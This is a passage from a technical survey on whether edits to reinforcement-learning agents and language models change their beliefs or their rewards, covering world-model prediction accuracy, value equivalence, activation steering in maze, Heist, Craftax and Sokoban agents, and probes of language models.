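| DreamerV3 | physical state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2 | physical state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| LeWM | physical state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| TD-MPC2 | one image and true velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWM | one image and true velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

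When TD-MPC2 received an image and velocities as input, its 30-step predictions were nearly useless, but it did about as well as the version that received the physical state. LeWM's predictions were far better, but its return was less than a quarter of TD-MPC2's. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider point out that swinging the pole up takes more than 30 steps, so good predictions over 30 steps may not be enough for LeWM's planner.

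TD-MPC2 was also trained on three images at a time, with and without the true velocities. Adding the velocities raised LRC after ten steps from 29.6% to 80.8% but barely changed the return, so TD-MPC2 evidently didn't need the better predictions to achieve it.

One objection is that 30 steps is too strict a test, since TD-MPC2 plans only three steps ahead and DreamerV3 doesn't use its dynamics predictor when it acts. Random actions also lead to unfamiliar situations, so the researchers repeated the test on each agent's own trajectories. LRC was equal or lower in every case except LeWM with images on Reacher. A low LRC also doesn't show which component is at fault. When the researchers planned with a perfect simulator and added noise only to the encoder, LRC collapsed, though the return could stay high.

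The mismatch also appears beyond the three toy tasks, in a single TD-MPC2 agent with 317 million parameters trained on 30 control tasks from physical-state inputs. Across these tasks, the Spearman correlation between reward and LRC at 30 steps was −0.11 (p = 0.56). On most of the tasks with a walking robot, the agent earned close to the maximum reward with an LRC near zero. Thirty tasks are too few to rule out a modest correlation, but the walking-robot results show that a high return is not evidence of an accurate dynamics model.

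### When other components compensate

Calling a change to the dynamics model a "belief edit" is questionable if the agent's behaviour depends on expectations stored somewhere else. Poor accuracy alone doesn't make the label wrong, because a false prediction can still be the agent's belief.

The test described earlier, in which TD-MPC2 planned on its frozen dynamics without its reward, value and policy heads, supports that possibility. At long enough horizons, its return fell well short only on Pendulum and CartPole with images, where LRC was near zero. On Reacher, which needed only one step of lookahead, the stripped agent succeeded with either images or physical state as input. The same hand-written cost function worked for the physical-state agents, so a badly chosen one can't explain the failures. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that the heads compensate for inaccurate dynamics. Because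 they removed all the heads at once, the test doesn't show which one compensates most.

Compensation means that an edit to the dynamics model may change only part of what the agent expects. Suppose the corridor agent scores plans as TD-MPC2 does, and an experimenter makes its dynamics model predict a wall between cells 4 and 5. An agent that fully took the wall into account would expect never to reach the cheese and would value every cell at 0. But this agent's stored value for cell 4 is still 1, which is correct only if there is no wall. Planning one step ahead from cell 3, it scores going right at 0.9 and going left at 0.729, the same as before the edit. When it plans two steps ahead, going right twice runs into the predicted wall but still scores 0.81, because the plan ends in cell 4. The best plan that starts by going left scores 0.729, so the agent still goes right.

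Editing only the value function does the reverse. Lowering the stored value of cell 4 to 0 would make the one-step planner turn left, even though its dynamics model would still predict an open path to the cheese.

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, show how much a value function can hold about the world. In the corridor, arriving in cell s′ is worth

M(s′) = r(s′) + γV(s′)

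which gives 0, 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for cells 1 to 5. In cell 3, "left" has a value of 0.729, and only cell 2 matches, so "left" must lead to cell 2. "Right" has a value of 0.9, so it must lead to cell 4. The same lookup works in cells 2 and 4. The action values and the reward function together therefore contain every move in the corridor, without any dynamics model. If the cheese were in the middle, cells 2 and 4 would be equally valuable and the lookup could not tell them apart.

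Training on more goals removes such ties. Letcher and colleagues prove that one generic goal is enough to identify the transitions in a finite deterministic environment. In stochastic environments, their guarantee requires at least as many goals as states. Their method, P-learning, keeps the action values fixed and adjusts a model of the transitions until the two agree. In a grid of four rooms, it recovered the transitions almost perfectly from 1 goal in the deterministic version, 4 with wind and 20 with random teleporting. On Reacher, they trained an agent on four goals about position only, extracted its implicit model and trained new policies inside that model. The new policies were close to optimal even at reaching chosen angular velocities.

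The accuracy of the extracted model also had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with the agent's performance, compared with −0.11 for TD-MPC2's explicit dynamics, although the agents and tasks were different. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that TD-MPC2's policy and value networks may contain such predictive information, but they didn't extract it.

P-learning cannot show whether an unknown edit changed the agent's beliefs or its reward, because the analyst must already know the reward function to use it. Suppose someone makes the reward swap in the corridor, all the values adjust to it, and an analyst applies the lookup with the old reward function. "Left" from cell 2 now has a value of 1, which matches only cell 5 in the analyst's table. "Right" from cell 4 has a value of 0, which matches only cell 1. The analyst would wrongly conclude that the agent believes the two ends of the corridor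 have changed places, when only its reward has changed.

### How reward shapes the latent state

The encoder can mix belief and value too, because reward errors help to train it. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *HarmonyDream*, write the loss of a Dreamer world model as

L = w_o L_o + w_r L_r + w_d L_d

for errors in observations, rewards and dynamics. In DreamerV2 the weights are roughly equal, but L_o adds up errors over every pixel while the reward is a single number. L_r was about a hundredth the size of L_o in their robot-arm tasks. Raising w_r to 10 or 100 made the agent learn much faster.

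The reward weight also changed what the model predicted about the world. Ma and colleagues trained DreamerV2 on a fixed set of recordings of an arm pulling up a lever. With w_r = 1, the model learned a false link between the arm's movements and the lever's, and it predicted both the lever and the reward incorrectly in an episode where the arm failed to lift it. With w_r = 100, it predicted both correctly, and its latent states were better for recovering the true state of the scene. Since the recordings were the same, the greater reward weight had changed the model's belief about the lever. But the model still needed the observation loss. Without it, DreamerV2 did worse and its results varied widely.

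DreamerV3 seems to depend less on reward for its representation. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, trained versions of the agent on 14 tasks, preventing either the reconstruction errors or the reward and value errors from shaping the latent state. Performance depended mostly on the reconstruction errors. This makes DreamerV3's latent state a better place for belief edits than one trained mostly on reward. But the experiment didn't test whether the latent state also carries predicted reward, and an agent can perform well either way.

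An agent trained on reward may retain different facts from one trained on prediction. *Reward, or the Observation Stream?* compares encoders on a simulated jet engine with two hidden conditions, slow wear and a layer of dirt that masks the wear and can be removed by maintenance. An encoder trained by PPO tracked the dirt, which the policy had to react to, and discarded the wear. An encoder trained to predict the sensor stream recovered the wear better but did not track the dirt. If the PPO encoder has no representation of wear, nobody could use it to install a belief about wear.

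A latent state that keeps only the facts relevant to reward still allows clean belief edits, provided the experimenter edits only those facts. A latent state that stores the reward itself is more troublesome. For example, the corridor agent's encoder might compute a number u, the worth of the cheese, which the reward head outputs when the agent reaches the cheese. Suppose an experimenter changes u from 1 to 0. The cheese is still in cell 5, and the agent still expects to be able to reach it, but it no longer has a reason to go. The reward head is unchanged as a function of the full latent state, so the earlier definition would call this a belief edit. It makes more sense to hold fixed the facts about the scene than every number in the latent state. By that standard, this is a reward edit, because the agent now gives the same outcome a different reward.

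### Models that only have to get the values right

MuZero takes reward-shaped training much further. One of its networks encodes the observation, a second takes a latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state and the reward, and a third outputs a policy and a value. Training unrolls the model for a few steps and penalises errors in reward, policy and value. No loss term trains the latent state to reconstruct an image or match the encoder's output at the next step. Even a site label is awkward here, because the same network outputs the reward prediction and the next state.

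The idea behind such models is value equivalence. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the Bellman update, which works out the value of a state from one step of prediction:

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

The average is over the actions a chosen by policy π and the next states s′ predicted by the model. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions v if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets. Suppose a door leads to the hall, and the hall and the kitchen are both worth 0.9. A model that predicts the kitchen gives the same update as one that predicts the hall, so a loss based only on values can't correct the wrong prediction.

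The mistake matters as soon as someone changes the reward. If an experimenter makes a cup in the kitchen worth 1, the agent will go through the door to get it and find itself in the hall. The experimenter has changed only the reward, but the agent now behaves like one with a false belief, because it already had a false belief that didn't show in its behaviour under the old reward.

Adding policies and functions narrows the choice of models. For a known reward, Grimm and colleagues bound the dimension of the set of equivalent transition models by

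|S| (|S||A| − mk)

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, m is the number of independent policies and k the number of independent functions. With five states, two actions and two such policies, the bound is 5 × (10 − 2k). It reaches zero at k = 5, when only the true model is left. An agent trained on one reward rarely gets that much variety. The result also fits with the theorem of Letcher and colleagues, in which a world with chance needs as many goals as states.

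*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) proves, under a mild smoothness assumption, that minimising a variant of MuZero's loss also minimises a value-equivalence loss for the agent's own policy. The proof guarantees little about other policies, and He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) found in *What model does MuZero learn?* that trained agents fall short even for their own. They trained 30 agents each on Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout, then compared the model's predicted rewards for a sequence of actions with the true ones. Errors were close to zero over short horizons and grew over longer ones, even for the agent's usual behaviour. They were larger for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose.

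He and colleagues then tested how much planning the model could support. They removed the value network from the search and estimated the value of its end points by simulating random actions in the model. When they also removed the policy prior, which steers the search towards actions the agent already favours, planning failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. In Cart Pole it worked somewhat, but far worse than the same search with a perfect simulator. The prior helps partly because it keeps the search where the model is accurate. He and colleagues speculate that MuZero's model may serve mainly as a richer way to compute values and policies.

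MuZero is therefore a poor source of labelled reward edits. A new reward usually has a visible effect only if it makes unfamiliar actions attractive, and the model predicts the consequences of those actions worst. If the policy prior is left unchanged, it also biases the search towards the old behaviour.

Kim puts TD-MPC2 in the same value-equivalent group as MuZero. This slightly understates the difference between them, because TD-MPC2 is also trained to predict its next encoded latent state. But it has no reconstruction loss, so the encoder can drop any fact that doesn't affect reward, value or those predictions.

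### Training the world model without reward

The most direct remedy is to keep reward out of world-model training. LeWM does this, and its physical-state version had the best predictions on CartPole by a wide margin. The researchers write the planner's cost function themselves, and there is no value function to retain old expectations, so changing the goal in the cost function is about as clear as a reward change can be.

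Reward can still affect such a model through its training data. Half of LeWM's training episodes came from a TD-MPC2 agent that had learned the task, so the data included many more successful states than random behaviour would have produced. This affects which predictions the model gets right, even though its loss doesn't include reward.

A bigger drawback is performance on images. On image-based CartPole, LeWM's returns were only 151 to 195, depending on how many frames it received and whether the researchers added velocities. It did better on Reacher, with an 81.5% success rate. An edit classifier needs agents that can do their tasks, because poor performance can hide the effect of an edit.

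The jet-engine study is more encouraging. Its researchers trained the encoder on the sensor stream, froze it, and then trained a PPO policy on top. This method matched ordinary PPO on the default reward and preserved more information about wear. Training a new policy on a new reward can't change the frozen encoder, but the policy still has no separate reward component. The design therefore helps more with labeling belief edits correctly than with making reward edits.

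### Separate groups in the latent state

In *CausalDreamer*, Jha, Lukas and colleagues (2026) instead divide the latent state by what each part is for. They start with a pretrained model of the Dreamer 4 type, freeze its tokenizer and convert each frame's representation into four groups. Two groups receive the agent's action and two don't. A reward predictor reads one group that receives the action and one that doesn't. All four groups together must reconstruct the original representation. The researchers then fine-tune the dynamics model to predict the new groups.

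The researchers tested the division by rendering the same simulator states with different backgrounds in two tasks. The backgrounds didn't affect reward, so the change should have appeared only in the groups that the reward predictor doesn't read. On average, 79% of the change appeared there in one task and 74% in the other, compared with 44% and 46% for the corresponding parts of the original representation. About a quarter of a change that was irrelevant to reward therefore still reached the reward-relevant groups.

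Jha and colleagues did not test the reverse, whether facts that matter for reward stay out of the other two groups, and their loss doesn't penalise such leaks. The division is also looser during planning, because the dynamics model's own reward head scores candidate plans and has access to all four groups. CausalDreamer averaged 0.199 on ten familiar tasks, against 0.175 for the pretrained model, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1. On variants with a new background, object or maze, CausalDreamer scored 0.307 and the pretrained model 0.246. Neither did meaningfully better than random in new environments. With scores this low, many edits would have no clear effect on behaviour.

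Even a perfect version would not separate belief from value, because the groups sort facts by whether reward depends on them. The cheese's position is relevant to reward, so it belongs in a reward-relevant group, but changing that position is still a belief edit. An experimenter who labelled every edit to a reward-relevant group a "reward edit" would mislabel the object swap, which is the clearest belief edit in the corridor.

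### Measuring an edit before labelling it

None of these designs guarantees the label, so it is safer to treat the edited site as a prediction about what the edit will do and then test it. For each edit, an experimenter could measure the decoded scene, the one-step prediction and the reward for a given set of facts, as in the corridor, using random edits of equal size as a control. The experimenter would accept the label only if the edit changed the measurements it was meant to change and left the others unchanged, and would discard cases where the measurements were too noisy to decide. Measuring any stored values would also show whether the rest of the agent had updated to reflect the edit.

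For the imagined wall, this procedure would find that the predicted next state changed but the stored value of cell 4 did not. The experimenter could still label this a "belief edit", but would know not to expect the agent to behave as if it fully believed in the wall. For u, the decoded scene would stay the same and the reward at the cheese would fall, so the label would be "reward edit" despite where the edit was made.

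The procedure has two drawbacks. A dynamics model with an LRC near zero makes it hard to determine what an agent expects several steps ahead, so the experimenter can trust only short predictions. The experimenter also has to choose a threshold below which a change counts as zero, and a strict threshold would leave a dataset of unusually clean edits. A classifier that does well on those could still do badly on the mixed edits people make in practice.

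The classifier's training could also be circular. If the classifier receives the same decoded facts and reward readings that determined the labels, it only has to relearn the experimenter's rule. It would score almost perfectly but be useless for a network without a reward head. Its input must therefore exclude those measurements.

### Which agents to start with

The best starting point would be an agent that learned its dynamics without reward, searches far enough ahead to reach its goals, and has a replaceable reward function and no stored values. LeWM with physical-state inputs and a planner comes closest among the agents that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested. TD-MPC2 with physical-state inputs and its heads removed is another option, although reward helped train its encoder. Both agents receive the relevant quantities as numbers, which avoids the problem of perception. Any success with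 them would still have to carry over to images.

For images, PlaNet with separate reward heads remains attractive for the reasons given earlier, but its LRC is unknown and would be the first thing to measure. The neurosymbolic version of DreamerV3 has a more transparent reward function but requires choosing the named properties in advance.

Standard DreamerV3 is well known, has a decoder, and learns its latent state mainly from reconstruction, but reward errors still reach its encoder, and it doesn't use its reward head to choose actions. It would be a better candidate if the experimenter blocked the reward errors during training, as Hafner and colleagues did in their 14-task comparison, and let a planner choose the actions.

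## Experiments that edit policies trained end to end

An edit classifier trained on modular agents would eventually have to label edits to networks with no decoder, dynamics model or reward head. Researchers have edited such networks in agents that solve mazes, collect keys, survive in a wilderness and push boxes, and in language models. Many of these edits changed behaviour as intended, but it is much less clear whether they changed a belief or a goal.

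### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues chose the maze network in 2023 partly because it had not learned exactly what its training was meant to teach. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right 5 × 5 squares. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes ignored it and walked to the top-right corner. The researchers studied about 5,000 mazes with a decision square, where the paths to the cheese and the corner separate. Using three distances, they predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The distances were from the cheese to the corner in a straight line, and from the decision square to the cheese both in steps and in a straight line.

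The straight-line distance to the cheese still affected the mouse's behaviour after the researchers controlled for the number of steps. Only the number of steps should matter to an agent that maximises discounted reward. How strongly this network steers the mouse towards the cheese therefore depends on where the cheese appears in the image, so an edit that changes the network's representation of the cheese's location can also change how strongly the mouse pursues it.

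The edited layer has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that roughly matches the layout of the maze. In eleven of them, the positive activations appear where the cheese is. To find out what these channels pass on to the rest of the network, the team ran the network on one maze and copied the eleven channels' activations into a run on another. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely action at the decision square 40% of the time when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place.

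The 11% means the channels carry some information besides the cheese's position. The 40% is not a success rate, because even moving the real cheese wouldn't always change the best action at that square. In an earlier version of the test, in their original post, Mini and colleagues averaged the change in action probabilities over whole mazes. The contrast was smaller, at 1.26% for a different cheese position and 0.88% for the same one. For eleven other channels the figures were 0.54% and 0.60%, so the cheese's position made little difference there.

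The team also wrote activations in by hand, setting one activation to +5.5 in channel 55 or one in each of the eleven channels to +1.0. They removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn, and scored the path from the start to that square by the geometric mean of its action probabilities:

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

On 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 with channel 55 alone and 0.695 with all eleven channels. This difference compounds over a path. If every step of a ten-step path had the average probability, the mouse would walk it without a wrong step 1.3% of the time with channel 55 alone and 2.6% of the time with all eleven. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in ways the team had not found. The edits also steered the mouse to some places more reliably than others. In the comments on the post,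 one of the researchers guessed that editing about eleven activations would send the mouse to the top left half the time, but to the bottom right only about 14% of the time.

### Belief or motivation?

The post described the channels as a "motivational API", a set of controls for the agent's goals. The commenter CatGoddess thought channel 55 was at least as likely to be the agent's belief about the cheese. When the cheese moves, the agent's idea of where it is should change first.

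In one reply, the team defined "cheese-seeking motivation" as the part of the network's computation that attracts the agent to a target, which follows the cheese if there is any. They added that any motivation must eventually reduce to operations that don't look motivational by themselves. Another reply explained the team's wording more specifically, saying that several channels track the cheese, but each seems to make the mouse more likely to pursue it under slightly different conditions. For example, the post had reported that channel 42 affected behaviour only in certain parts of the maze.

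CatGoddess agreed that motivation reduces to simpler operations, but had a second objection, that editing beliefs wouldn't give reliable control over a smarter agent. No belief, in CatGoddess's view, corresponds neatly to a task such as putting the red balls in the blue basket, and any part of the agent that did allow such control would deserve to be called the agent's values. The team replied that they were more interested in understanding how training produces motivations than in practical control of advanced agents.

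Another of the team's experiments is relevant to CatGoddess's first question. With the mouse at the start of a maze, they ran the network on that maze with and without cheese and called the difference in activations the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector at every step made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese. Random changes of similar size made it wander incoherently.

A cheese vector from one maze usually did nothing in another unless the cheese was in the same place or close to it. If the vector encoded a desire for cheese, subtracting it should instead reduce cheese-seeking wherever the cheese is. Adding the vector had little effect, which makes sense if it encodes the presence of cheese at a location and the network can already see the cheese there. Subtracting it often, but not always, made the mouse behave just as it did in a maze with no cheese. One reader of the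 post by Mini and colleagues concluded that the agent simply stops seeing the cheese, and suggested trying the subtraction at later and later layers, on the theory that planning must have begun where the subtraction stops working.

All the edits were also modelled on changes in what the mouse sees. The copied activations came from mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the cheese vector came from removing the cheese, and the +5.5 imitates the activation that cheese produces. Even the "top-right vector", which drew the mouse towards the corner, came from comparing a maze with a version whose open squares reached higher. None of the edits started from a change in reward, so it seems more reasonable to call them belief edits than reward edits.

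But the evidence doesn't rule out a third possibility, that the channels form a map of squares worth walking to. Such a map would also be tied to positions, so a vector taken from it would fail to transfer to mazes with the cheese elsewhere. In training, the mouse used the cheese's position only to go there, so the network didn't need to represent "cheese is here" separately from "go here". A network trained to use the position in two ways could separate them. Suppose researchers trained a mouse to approach the cheese under a white light and avoid it under a red one, then made the +5.5 edit under the red light. The channel would carry the cheese's position if the mouse avoided the edited square, and attraction if the mouse still went there.

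For the existing network, a probe on later layers could stand in for the decoded scene by showing whether those layers represent cheese at the edited square, the real one or both. The network has no reward head and doesn't predict its next cell. It doesn't predict its next image either, so the experimenter can't look for prediction errors. The recovery test described earlier, in which new observations correct a false belief but not a changed desire, also doesn't work, because the network has no memory and an edit made once is gone at the next step whatever it changed.

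In a later discussion, a reader proposed training DreamerV3 on the same mazes and editing either its latent state or its actor. Someone who had worked with the maze network expected both the cheese vector and the retargeting to work in DreamerV3 too. Because DreamerV3 has a decoder and a reward head, the experiment would show what the disputed edit changes in that agent, though the original network might work differently.

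### A key the agent may think it has

The maze contains only one object to collect. A follow-up project used Heist, a game from the same collection, in which the agent picks up a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open the locks between it and a gem. The agent's network was similar to the maze network but smaller, with five convolutional layers instead of fifteen. It had no equivalent of the cheese channels, since the same channels responded to all four objects, at different strengths.

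In the main test, the agent stood in a cross-shaped maze with no locks and one object in each arm, so it could take any of them first. It chose the blue key 93% of the time. The experimenters then added the same number to every activation in a late convolutional layer. With +4.8, the agent went for the green key 94% of the time, and with −5.8 it went for the red key 52% of the time. It could still find its way around the maze.

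The agent may have switched from the blue key to the green one because the edit gave it a false belief about its progress, not because its preferences changed. In the network's normal activity, strongly negative activations mark the parts of the maze that the agent still has to visit, and they rise towards zero as it collects each object. In one episode, a channel's average rose from −12.6 to −0.8. Adding a constant therefore makes the activations resemble those from later in the game, when the agent already has the blue key and should go for the green one.

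This explanation doesn't fit all the results. It isn't clear why a negative number should send the agent to the red key. In an earlier layer, adding just 0.3 sent it there 75% of the time, and nobody could have predicted the right number. The edit may also work through a route that the network doesn't normally use to choose its target.

Heist allows a behavioural test that the maze doesn't. With a blue lock between the agent and the green key, an agent that believed it had the blue key should try to walk through the lock, while an agent that had only come to prefer green should still fetch the blue key first to open it. A second check would be to run a probe for which keys the agent has collected on the edited activations. The project's own probes identified the agent's next target with up to 99.3% accuracy, but the next target normally depends on which keys remain, so that accuracy doesn't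 show whether the probes read a fact about the game or the agent's goal.

Another edit in the same project stayed within the normal range of activations. Setting the activations to zero in three arms of the maze sent the agent to the fourth arm in every test. The agent avoided a zeroed region whichever object was there, so the edit didn't remove a belief about a particular key or a liking for it. The activations seem to represent something like "there is still something to do here". This combines a fact with a value, which always went together in training because every object left in the maze was worth collecting.

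As with the maze network, an experimenter could use probes to build a substitute for the decoded scene, but would have no reward head to compare it with.

### Goals that were easier to move by changing weights

Craftax is a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft, in which an agent earns rewards for a long list of achievements. In one project, researchers tried to change what a Craftax agent, a transformer with about five million parameters, pursued. They trained linear probes to predict the agent's likely goals from its activations, then used the probes' directions as steering vectors. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that received only the raw observation, since the agent's surroundings and inventory usually make the next sensible goal obvious. Steering did not make the agent pursue other goals.

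The agent may still represent its goals despite this result. They may be stored in a form that a linear probe can't find, or the steering vectors may have had the wrong direction or size. But without the comparison with raw observations, someone might have labelled the steering attempts "reward edits" because of where they were applied.

The team had more success editing weights. They trained copies of the agent further with different rewards, such as one only for killing cows. They then put between 500 and 50,000 of a retrained copy's five million weights into the original agent. The edited agent did about as well on the new reward as the retrained copy.

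Unlike the edits to the maze network, these transplants started from a change in reward, but that alone doesn't make them reward edits. An agent rewarded only for killing cows may also get better at recognising cows or at predicting where they will go. The researchers thought the transplants strengthened reflexes such as attacking a nearby cow, and they found no sign of a general search that they could redirect to a new goal. Strengthening a reflex would be an edit to the actor, so its label under the earlier definitions would be "neither".

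Probes for the map and inventory could show whether the transplant changed what the agent registers about the scene. Finding no change would rule out one kind of belief edit, but it wouldn't distinguish a change of reward from a change of reflex. To tell those apart, researchers could place the cow behind an obstacle that the agent had to remove first. An agent that valued killing cows and could plan would remove the obstacle, while a reflex that needs a cow nearby would not be triggered.

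A transplant isn't an activation edit, so using transplants as reward edits and steering vectors as belief edits would bring back the problem of mixing lasting and one-time edits in one dataset.

### Plans in an agent without a world model

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports edits to something that looks like neither a belief nor a goal. The agent has no built-in world model or search algorithm. It plays Sokoban on an 8 × 8 board with four boxes and four targets. Its three recurrent layers each hold 32 numbers for every square of the board, and the agent updates these layers three times before each move.

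The researchers trained linear probes to predict two things about each square:

- whether the agent will step onto the square later in the episode, and if so from which direction
- whether the agent will push a box off the square, and if so which way.

The possible answers to each are the four directions and "never". A probe given only the 32 numbers for one square did far better than one given the raw observation of that square. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps of an episode, the predictions became more accurate with each internal update, as they would if the agent were working out a plan. In some examples, the agent first represented a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

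To test whether the agent follows these representations, the team built levels with a short route and a long one. Normally the agent takes the short route. The edit adds a probe's direction w for the chosen answer to the activations g of a square:

g′ = g + w

They added the direction for "never" to squares on the short route at every step. At the start of the long route, they also added the direction for moving along it, until the agent had made that move. The routes were for the agent in one set of levels and for a box in the other. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each kind, with directions from untrained probes as a control.

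| Layer edited | Agent's route | Control | Box's route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The controls succeeded surprisingly often, and success rates for the agent-route controls had standard deviations above 30 percentage points across random probes. The trained directions still did much better in every case. In the examples the researchers show, the decoded plan also switched to the long route after the edit.

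The earlier definition of a belief edit doesn't cover predictions of the agent's own choices, so it leaves out changes to a plan, even though a plan could count as a belief because it is a prediction of what the agent will do and where the boxes will go. The edited agent may still represent every wall and box correctly and predict correctly what each push would do. The edit changes which actions the agent expects to take, and that expectation is closer to an intention.

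Its final goal also hasn't changed in any obvious way, since it still puts all the boxes on their targets. If an edit changes only the plan, the best label is "neither". In Okcu and colleagues' terms, the agent would be taking an action that ranks lower than another under its own beliefs and preferences.

However, the experiment doesn't establish that the "never" edit changed only the plan. The edit might make the agent treat the short route as blocked, which would be a belief edit, or make it dislike the squares on that route, which would be closer to a reward edit. Researchers could first check whether a probe detected walls on the short route after the edit, which would indicate a belief edit. They could also close the long route with the edit still in place. An agent with only a changed plan should notice that the plan no longer works and go back to the short route, as it did in the examples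 where its first route was blocked. An agent that believed the short route was blocked too should fail to solve the level. An agent that merely disliked those squares might cross them anyway if solving the level was worth more, so this test alone would not separate a mild dislike from a changed plan.

The Sokoban agent allows more measurements than the other reinforcement-learning agents in this section. Probes can read the board and the agent's plan, which includes predicted box movements, but only for the actions it plans to take. A true one-step prediction would also have to cover moves it has rejected. Because the agent has memory, researchers could stop an edit partway through an episode and see whether the plan recovers. But nothing in the agent predicts reward, so they would have to use its choices to infer a change in its goals.

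### Confidence and belief in language models

Language models are also end-to-end networks, but a researcher can ask them questions. The answers partly make up for the lack of separate world-model and reward components, provided the edit hasn't changed how the model answers.

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for an internal estimate of whether a model's current approach will succeed. They used the open model Qwen3-8B and 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash. The player receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. For the first paragraph after the player had worked out the rule, they subtracted the average activations before the word or mark that satisfied the rule from the average activations after it. The value axis is this difference averaged over all the conversations.

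Steering the model towards high value on competition mathematics problems made it more likely to say that a partial solution would reach the right answer, and less likely to stop and correct itself. Steering towards low value had the opposite effects. When the researchers asked whether the answer would be incorrect, steering towards high value made "yes" less likely, so the edit didn't just make the model agreeable. On programming problems, steering towards high value led to shorter solutions with fewer comments.

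"Value" here means expected success, so an edit along this axis looks more like a belief edit than a reward edit. In support of this, raising the value of an option within the user's message did not make the model choose it more often, which would have been expected if the axis measured how desirable the option was. But preferences also affect the axis. After the team trained 50 copies of the model to prefer one word over others, the preferred word had the highest value of the options in 36.2% of trials, up from 21%. Asking some of these models to use their preferred word in variable names also made their code shorter and less heavily commented.

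One explanation is that the trained model now expects to do well when it uses the word, because that is what its training rewarded. The model's preference would then have changed its expectation of success. This resembles the problem with the critic. A researcher can measure the model's stated confidence and its tendency to correct itself, but the experiment has no separate measure of how much the model values success. Alternatively, the edit may act directly on persistence and change stated confidence as a side effect, in which case the label would be "neither".

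*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studies a different distinction, between what a character believes and what is true. The model reads that Anna believes a cup is blue but that it is really red, then has to complete a sentence about either what Anna thinks or the actual cup. The researchers searched for small sets of directions in the activations that control the answer. Copying the activations along those directions from one run into another should change the answer accordingly.

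They found two mechanisms in three families of models. The first holds the colour but doesn't mark it as a belief or a fact. Directions they had fitted to change the answer about Anna also changed the answer about the real cup, with 87% to 95% of their usual effect. The second acts at the end of the question and selects which colour the model reports. To test it, they copied activations from a sentence about someone's belief that involved a different object and colour. The model switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was, and never reported the colour from the copied sentence. Removing this mechanism from one model, OLMo-2-7B, reduced its accuracy on questions about Anna's belief from 95.6% to zero.

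The "belief" in this experiment is Anna's. An edit that switches the answer from red to blue makes the model answer a different question, and doesn't show that the model now believes the cup is blue. By the definitions used here, that edit is "neither". An edit to the stored colour comes closer to a belief edit, because it can change what the model reports about the cup itself. The experiment doesn't involve goals, so it can't show whether models also keep beliefs separate from desires.

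In an instruction-tuned version of one of the models, a linear probe on the colour word's activations identified without error whether the word came from the sentence about Anna's belief or the one about reality. But the directions that controlled the colour in the answer didn't distinguish the two. An edit classifier that read those activations could therefore separate the sentences perfectly and still mispredict what an edit there would do. The evidence is limited because the main experiments used short template sentences and models with 7 or 14 billion parameters.

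### Which labels could be checked

The table compares these cases by the measurements that distinguished the edits in the corridor. The entries for scenes and predictions include probes that someone could train, though the original experiments may not have used them on edited activations.

| Edit | Scene or facts | Result of a given action | Reward | Best-supported label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese channels | probes | missing | missing | belief edit, unless the channels encode attraction |
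| Constant offset in Heist | probes for objects and keys held | missing | missing | unclear, possibly a belief edit |
| Weight transplant in Craftax | probes for map and inventory | missing | missing | reward edit or neither |
| Route edit in Sokoban | probes for the board | only along the agent's plan | missing | neither, if walls and preferences are unchanged |
| Value axis | the model's answers | the model's expectation of success | only through its choices | unclear |
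| Selection of Anna's belief or reality | the model's answers | not tested | not tested | neither |

The biggest gap is in the reward column. None of these networks has a reward head to test on stored states, so if a classifier labeled a change a "reward edit", there would be no direct way to check the label. Observing more choices helps only in situations where the explanations predict different choices, as they would with the blue lock and the red light. More runs through ordinary mazes would give a better estimate of how often the mouse goes to the edited square, but wouldn't show why it goes there.

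Probes can partly fill the other columns, but the missing measurements also make it harder to define the correct label. In the cheese channels, "the cheese is here" and "go here" may be a single signal that the network never had to split. A classifier trained on agents with separate parts would still have to choose one of its three labels, and a confident choice wouldn't mean that the distinction exists in the network. Researchers could at least measure how often the classifier is wrong on networks built so that the role of each signal is known in advance.

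## Whether tests built on known models carry over to others

No published study appears to have trained an edit classifier on modular agents and then tested it on end-to-end policies, so the evidence on whether this would work is indirect. Most of it comes from language models in which researchers planted a behaviour or rule so that they could check what interpretability tools found.

The most closely related study is *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, which trains a network to infer what simulated pedestrians believe and want from the routes they take. The researchers wrote the simulator, so they knew each pedestrian's actual beliefs and preferences. They trained the network on 15 pedestrians and tested it on others with newly drawn preferences. Given a whole route, the network identified the correct destination in 56.9% of trips by the new pedestrians and 55.6%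 of trips by those it was trained on.

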